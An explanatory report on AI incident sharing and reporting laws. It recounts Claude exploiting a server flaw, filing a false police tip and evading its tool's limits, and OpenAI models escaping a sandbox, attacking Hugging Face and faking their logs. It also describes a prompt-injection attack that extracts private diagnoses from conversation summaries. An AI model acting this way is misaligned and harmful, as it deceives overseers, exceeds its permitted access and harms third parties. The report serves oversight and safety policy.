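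The Forum argues that near misses and other minor events should mainly be shared voluntarily. If a law required reports of every anomaly, serious cases could get lost among trivial ones, and companies would interpret vague definitions differently. Companies would also share less if telling another developer about a problem obliged them to tell the government. The Forum's own channel stays separate from compulsory schemes, according to the slides in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency.

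The worry about the volume of reports is reasonable, but it also led the FDA to accept device-failure summaries that surgeons could not see. Near misses could be hidden from outsiders in the same way if AI developers reported them only through a channel that six companies can read.

The argument that compulsory reporting discourages openness is stronger, and pilots' reluctance to report their mistakes to the FAA supports it. But Europe's aviation rules combine compulsory and voluntary reporting, so legislators don't have to choose between them.

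A reporting law would bind the Forum's members, so they benefit from a high threshold for mandatory reporting. One compromise would require developers to report a short list of clearly defined near misses, such as a model gaining unauthorized access to an outside computer, and give legal protection to anything else they share voluntarily.

### What Claude did on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, shows how useful fairly minor failures can be. It describes four kinds of behavior in Anthropic's model Claude. The table pairs each one with a test that another developer could build from the description.

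| What Claude did | A test for another developer's model |
|---|---|
| Used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | Put a similar flaw in a dummy server and see whether the agent exploits it |
| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website | Include a dummy police or medical form in a routine browsing task |
| Got around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee | Put data the agent needs behind a dummy paywall |
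| Used link-shortening services to evade limits in its web-fetching tool | Give the agent a shortened link to a page that the tool should refuse to open |

#### The false police tip

The case that attracted the most attention involved Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and filled in the police department's tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty.

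Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains how the tip got past the model's instructions. They prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. A false witness statement could harm an investigation, but "destructive" is a poor word for it. Another developer can learn from this without knowing anything about Claude's design. It should let agents submit forms only on approved sites, or have them practice on copies of web pages that can't send anything out.

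Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on September 28, 72 days after the event, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The public report followed 11 days later. The police had missed the tip because the notification email went to their spam folder, and they called the delay "unacceptable." Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behavior.

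#### What Anthropic left out

Some of the sites in the report belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said it had notified each agency and briefed the White House. It did not name the organizations publicly and gave less detail about each case, because some had asked not to be named and naming them could have led attackers to flaws in their systems. The Philadelphia case became identifiable anyway because the police confirmed it.

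The omissions matter little to other developers in the police case, where the lesson is about how the instructions were worded. They probably matter more for the server flaw, because a developer that wanted to reproduce that behavior would need to know what the model was trying to do and how obvious the flaw was. The Forum would be a natural place to share this fuller account once the site's owner had fixed the problem, but nobody outside the Forum knows whether Anthropic did so.

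Developers can sometimes publish transcripts. In September, Anthropic released one from an evaluation in which Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking a system even after researchers edited the text to make it clearer that the system was real. Other researchers can give the same text to a different model and see what it does next, much as a carmaker can replay another company's dangerous scene in a simulator.

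#### How one disclosure led to another

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

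The search had missed some runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that staff found them in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. They contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

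Anthropic had the January transcript for about seven months before anyone recognized what it contained. Besides complete logs, its staff needed a reason to suspect that supposedly isolated tests were connected to the internet, and OpenAI's disclosure gave them one. Even the wider search didn't lead Anthropic to report the police tip, perhaps because the company was looking for more serious events.

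There may also have been earlier warnings. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, asked Anthropic again in a follow-up letter whether anyone at the company or at Irregular, an outside firm, had noticed odd network traffic in the test environments before July 23. According to the letter, Anthropic's first reply had not addressed the question. Unexplained traffic of that kind would be a near miss worth sharing.

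### Summarizing failures in private conversations

Anthropic could search its own test transcripts freely. Customers' conversations are more sensitive, since they may contain medical details or company secrets, and there are far too many for employees to read. Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a way around both problems in *Clio* (2024), which describes a system that uses language models to find patterns across millions of conversations. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, set out its main steps:

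1. A small model reads each conversation and writes a short description of one aspect, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to omit identifying details.
2. Software groups similar descriptions and discards small groups, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations.
3. A larger model reads a sample of descriptions from each group and writes a title and a two-sentence summary.
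4. Another model grades each summary for privacy from 1 to 5, and a grade of 3 or more is acceptable.

A developer could look for failures by changing the first instruction to ask what the assistant did that the user had not wanted. A resulting summary might be "The assistant deleted files while tidying up a project," with a count of 400 conversations. Another developer could build a test from that sentence without seeing anybody's files.

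The minimum group size protects users but hides rare failures. If something goes wrong once in every 100,000 conversations, the developer has to analyze about five million before it can expect a group of 50. An event as unusual as the false police tip would never appear in a summary.

#### An attack on the summaries

The minimum group size can also help an attacker. Suppose the attacker knows that a certain 47-year-old man with a cough has asked Claude about an illness, and wants to know which illness. The attacker submits 49 conversations, each mentioning a man of that age with a cough and containing hidden instructions for the summarizing model to name the disease. The system publishes a summary only if the man's conversation brings the group to the minimum of 50, so the attacker knows that any summary of that group includes his conversation.

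Annamalai and colleagues tested this on their own copy of Clio, mixing 100 invented medical conversations, which served as targets, with real conversations from a public collection. When Claude models ran the system, the descriptions from the first step contained the disease in 49% of cases and the person's age in 22%, even before any attack.

When the attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, the attack identified the disease for up to 39% of targets with Claude models and 81% with Qwen, a family of open models. A language model guessing from the same facts without the summaries was right 22% of the time. In a more cautious version, the attacker guessed only when a summary matched. With Claude models this happened for 17% of targets, and every guess was correct.

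The attack weakened as the system analyzed more conversations, because the false conversations were less likely to end up in the target's group. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it produced a guess for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. All the guesses at the largest size were still correct. Anthropic's real analyses can cover millions of conversations, so the risk to a typical user is probably small, but that doesn't lessen the harm to someone whose diagnosis leaks.

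In August 2026 Anthropic, which now calls the system Anthropic Insights, began a pilot that let outside researchers use it to study Claude's users, and it published summaries from the pilot. It reported that independent testers had been unable to identify anyone. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider a researcher who plants conversations and then reads the results. Planting enough of them might take millions of conversations, but the copying campaigns that Anthropic reported were on that scale. (One of the three researchers works at Google, a competitor, though the experiment doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of Anthropic.)

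They doubt that better filters will solve the problem and prefer systems with formal privacy guarantees, such as URANIA. A guarantee like differential privacy would hold even against an attacker who plants conversations, but the noise it adds could again obscure rare failures.

Developers could lower the risk by sharing summaries only with each other, since the attack works only if the attacker can read the results. A confidential exchange like the Forum would therefore be safer than a public website, though not completely safe, because an employee of one member could plant conversations in another member's service. For a rare failure, a developer might do better to reproduce the fault with invented data and share that conversation.

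### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, several governments and AI companies met in Paris and signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which supports wider sharing. The signatories commit themselves to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems" and call rapid alerts essential for preventing one failure from setting off others.

The declaration goes beyond the Forum's agreement in two useful ways. It covers exchanges between companies and governments and between governments, as well as among developers. It also mentions "AI control incidents" and "precursor signals of serious harm," which would include at least the more alarming near misses. Governments also promise confidential channels for employees to raise concerns about serious risks, so an engineer could report a risk even if the company chose to keep quiet about it.

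The declaration's signatories "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way and sharing timely information about them, but they agree only to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help. The text sets no deadline for an alert, does not define a serious incident and does not say who should receive the information. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, considers the declaration too weak.

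*Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists the first signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies. The Dutch government's later list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out one of the companies, Sakana AI.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting. Amazon is on neither list. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are therefore the only members of the Frontier Model Forum that signed. None of the Chinese developers that these three companies accuse of copying their models signed.

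## Incident reporting laws for AI models

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement and the Paris declaration are voluntary, but some incident reports are now compulsory. The main rules are Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. All of them focus on serious harm, so they do not cover most near misses.

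### The four regimes

Article 73 applies to companies that supply *high-risk* AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or emergency calls. The code of practice covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act treats as a *systemic risk*. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act requires every developer of such a model to report serious incidents, and the code explains how to do so. The two American laws cover *frontier developers*, companies that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk at a tenth of that amount.

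The American columns below are based on AGORA's copy of the California statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026).

| | Article 73 | EU code of practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Suppliers of high-risk systems | Developers of models with systemic risk | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
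| Trigger | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | A "critical safety incident" | The same as SB 53 |
| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | The same, with 5 days for cybersecurity breaches | 15 days | 72 hours |
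| Recipient | National authority | The EU's AI Office | California's Office of Emergency Services | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
| Confidentiality | Authorities must protect trade secrets | Authorities must protect trade secrets | Exempt from public-records requests | Exempt from public-records requests |
| Published | No duty to publish reports | No duty to publish reports | Anonymized annual summary from 2027 | Anonymized annual summary from 2028 |
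| Applies from | August 2026 | August 2025, for the underlying duty | January 2026 | January 2027 |

A *critical safety incident* is any of these four events:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A "catastrophic risk" materializes and causes harm. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of destroying over $1 billion of property, in one incident. The model must have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evaded control.
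- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk." Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

If such an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both American laws also require the company to warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

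New York's ordinary deadline is shorter than California's and harder to postpone. New York's reporting period starts once the company knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, while California's starts when the company "discovers" the incident. If an engineer finds strong evidence of an incident on March 1, but the company's lawyers don't agree that one occurred until March 29, the New York report would be due on March 4. The company could argue that its California report wasn't due until April 13.

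The penalties are small. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report, and $3 million for later violations, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher. A large developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million, so the first fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. That is a weak deterrent for a company that fears losing much more from the bad publicity a report could bring.

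Article 73 could also be hard to enforce when it first applies. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the EU has postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Until then, a company might argue that its system is not yet legally high-risk. The postponed requirements include keeping logs, so investigators may also have little to examine.

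### Three invented events

Most of the differences between these laws show up in three simple cases.

1. An ambulance service uses software built on a language model to decide which calls to answer first. The model mistakes a heart attack for indigestion, and the caller dies waiting.
2. A coding agent doing routine work for its developer edits its own activity log to hide that it has copied a password. Staff notice the next day, before any harm occurs.
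3. An agent at a water company misunderstands a maintenance request and tries to shut down a city's pumps. A permission check blocks the command.

The table assumes that the European high-risk rules apply in full.

| | Article 73 | EU code of practice | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Report within 10 days | Report within 10 days | No report |
| Deception | No report | Probably no report | Report only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
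| Blocked shutdown | No report | No report | No report |

The death needn't be reported in California or New York, because a wrong answer from a model that is otherwise working normally is probably not a "loss of control," though SB 53 does not define the phrase. Even 60 deaths from the same mistake would probably not count, because a wrong answer is not a weapon, a cyberattack, a serious crime or an escape. In Europe, both the software company and the model's developer would report the death, and somebody would have to notice that the two reports were about the same event.

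The American laws cover the deceptive agent better because they recognize one kind of near miss. However, the developer is the first to judge whether the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. A company could reasonably see one copied password as a minor fault or as a sign that its monitoring would fail against a more dangerous model.

None of the laws requires a report of the blocked shutdown. The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. If the agent had disguised its command to get past the developer's monitoring, the American laws might require a report, even though the danger to the city would have been the same.

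New York lawmakers first passed a broader bill, which also covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm," according to the law firm Willkie (2025). An earlier text from the New York State Senate applied this test to a frontier model acting autonomously, among other events, so it might have covered the pumps. The final act instead uses California's narrower definition, including its deception trigger, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

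### The Hugging Face break-in

California's law was tested in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards to measure how well they could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how the models found a previously unknown flaw in the test environment's only link to the outside. They then moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet, and attacked Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the test answers. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site citing an outside investigation, reported that about 700 agents joined the attack and that agents faked parts of their own activity logs.

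On August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told state legislators that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody was hurt, and there was no sign of damage approaching $1 billion, so only the deception trigger could have applied. The law excludes tests designed to elicit deception, but OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking, so the exclusion did not cover it, contrary to KQED's report. The faked logs might therefore have been reportable if they showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The official may not have known about them, since the outside investigators published their report later that month.

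The European code might have covered the break-in as a serious cybersecurity breach, at least for the one model involved that OpenAI had already released.

OpenAI originally opposed SB 53 but later asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) likewise argues that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Other states are copying California's approach. Illinois has also enacted incident reporting for frontier AI, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026).

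Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear" whether any company was obeying the California law. The Office of Emergency Services must deliver its first annual summary by January 1, 2027, and State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* shows no summary filed so far. If the summary contains no incidents, readers won't know whether none met the threshold or companies failed to report those that did.

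### Which jurisdictions cover near misses

None of the legal definitions that Sidhu and colleagues compared in July 2026 covers near misses in general. The AI Act covers only harm that has happened, and the California and New York laws add only the deception trigger. Under the European code, a near miss can be a reason for a developer to reassess its safety framework, but the developer does not have to report it.

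This gap appears to be common. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information available up to August 31. Sixteen had relatively stable arrangements for monitoring AI risks, but only six had them for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Seven had them for passing risk information and cases across borders and holding joint exercises.

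Even six is probably too high for near misses alone. Only one of the score's six indicators concerns near misses, so a country could score well without covering them. The others include whether a country has an official reporting channel and whether its authorities have handled any actual incidents. The United States and several EU members are among the 24 countries, and their main AI reporting laws mostly leave out near misses.

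### Why a report is not yet a pool

If a developer tells California that its agent has learned to forge activity logs, SB 53 does not require the state to warn other developers, who would want to test their own agents for this immediately.

California may pass the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies," after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. It is unclear whether "appropriate state agencies" includes New York's regulator. New York's law is more flexible because it lets the regulator send reports to any other governmental entity. In the EU, national authorities must notify the European Commission of serious incidents. These exchanges could help governments see patterns, but none of them gives engineers at rival developers information about what to fix.

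The public will learn even less. People cannot get the reports through records requests, and CalMatters noted that even legislators may receive versions with alleged trade secrets removed. The annual summaries should be more accessible, but an incident from early January 2027 might not appear in one until January 2028, when the developer may have already replaced the model. Because there are so few frontier developers, a detailed description could reveal which company was involved, but other developers would learn little from a vague one.

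The reports themselves may not contain much. California and New York require their forms to ask for only four things:

- the date
- why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short description
- whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model

Neither law requires the form to include the model's version, logs or exposure, so an official could struggle to tell whether three reports concerned the same flaw. The European Commission's template includes software versions and the likely cause, and leaves the definitive cause to a final report. This information seems more useful to engineers, if they can get access to it.

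A future federal rule could split incident records further, because California and New York may both let companies follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of the state's. New York would still require a copy of each report, but California would not.

Some information about near misses may reach the states in other ways. Large developers must regularly send both states confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, and anyone can report a critical safety incident. But the offices are only required to review incident reports from developers, not those from the public, even if a user noticed something that the developer missed.

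### What the public databases contain

Engineers can read about other companies' failures in several public databases, which depend heavily on news reports. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone and has a leaderboard to encourage them. The OECD's monitor searches reputable news media. The OECD's definition of an incident excludes near misses, but its monitor also tracks "hazards," events that could plausibly lead to harm. A third database, AIAAIC, includes events that could have caused harm.

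These collections are small by the standards of other industries. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. NASA's aviation program received more reports than that on an average day in 2023. The growth is hard to interpret because it could reflect more failures, more use of AI or more interest from reporters.

News coverage distorts the mix of incidents as well as the total. Suppose reporters write about 90% of cases in which a chatbot insults a celebrity, but only 1% of those in which an agent deletes a small firm's files. If there are 10 insults and 1,000 deletions, a database built from the news will contain 9 insults and 10 deletions. The two will look about equally common, although deletions happen a hundred times as often. Reporters may also lose interest once a type of failure becomes familiar, so the number of recorded cases could fall while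 the problem grows.

The databases undercount near misses most, because a blocked command rarely makes news unless the company announces it. A company that stays silent will therefore look safer than one that investigates its logs and publishes the results. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, which did not mean that other developers had none. Meta has since reported unauthorized access by its agents, according to Mission Local.

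The AI Incident Database hosts several schemes for classifying incidents by cause or harm, but Sidhu and colleagues found that none had been applied to the whole collection. Researchers have still used such databases to identify recurring harms and risks that developers overlooked. The databases are a good source of cases to test, but poor evidence of how often each kind of failure occurs.

### Should near-miss reports be compulsory?

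Sidhu and colleagues cite researchers at Georgetown University who want companies to report every incident and near miss, regardless of severity. Supporters hope for earlier warnings and point out that harms that look trivial individually can add up to serious harm. Opponents, including the Frontier Model Forum, expect vague thresholds, too many reports and less voluntary sharing.

#### Early warning

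The OpenAI case gives supporters some evidence. Mission Local reported that the company detected irregular activity in May, weeks before the period outside investigators examined, which began on June 26. If a law had required a report within 15 days, the state would have had it by mid-June. The report might have prompted questions about the test environment before the attack on Hugging Face, but only if OpenAI had recognized that the activity was reportable and an official had understood it.

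A legal duty to report would not have helped with Anthropic's January incident, because for about seven months nobody at the company recognized what the transcript contained. The FAA had years of data on close passes near Reagan airport before the 2025 collision. Near-miss reports can give early warning, but someone still has to detect the events, combine the reports and act on them.

#### Vague thresholds

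Legislators can define a near miss precisely. California's definition of hard braking specifies how sharply a car must slow, for how long and on what kind of road. An equivalent for AI might be "the model used a password that nobody had authorized it to use." SB 53 defines reportable deception much more vaguely, even though that category is meant for very serious events. Vagueness is therefore a reason to write better definitions, in existing laws as well as new ones.

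Precise definitions can miss new kinds of failure. A rule about passwords would not have covered Claude's false police tip.

#### A flood of reports

Anthropic's search of its own records shows how much the reporting threshold matters. The first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, but only four incidents proved serious. If a regulator received every flagged transcript and spent $24 on each, roughly what NASA spends per aviation report, the reviews would cost about $220 million. Reviewing only the four serious incidents at that rate would cost less than $100, though investigating them properly would cost far more.

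Opponents are therefore right that companies should not have to report every automatic alert. Their argument is much weaker against a duty to report events that a company has investigated and confirmed. If the regulator still receives too many reports, companies could summarize repetitive ones, as device makers do for the FDA, provided the summaries are public.

#### Less voluntary sharing

This is the hardest claim to test. Compulsory and voluntary reporting coexist in European aviation, and OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents voluntarily while SB 53 was in force. But a state official later said that the Hugging Face break-in had not met the law's threshold, so its disclosure is weak evidence of how companies would behave under a broader law.

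Voluntary disclosure carries legal risks. California's attorney general announced an investigation of OpenAI after the break-in became public, and another company might decide to keep quiet about a similar incident. Mandatory reporting would make silence risky too. It would probably work better if it gave some protection to companies that reported promptly, as NASA's program does for pilots. The reporting sections of SB 53 and the RAISE Act offer no such protection.
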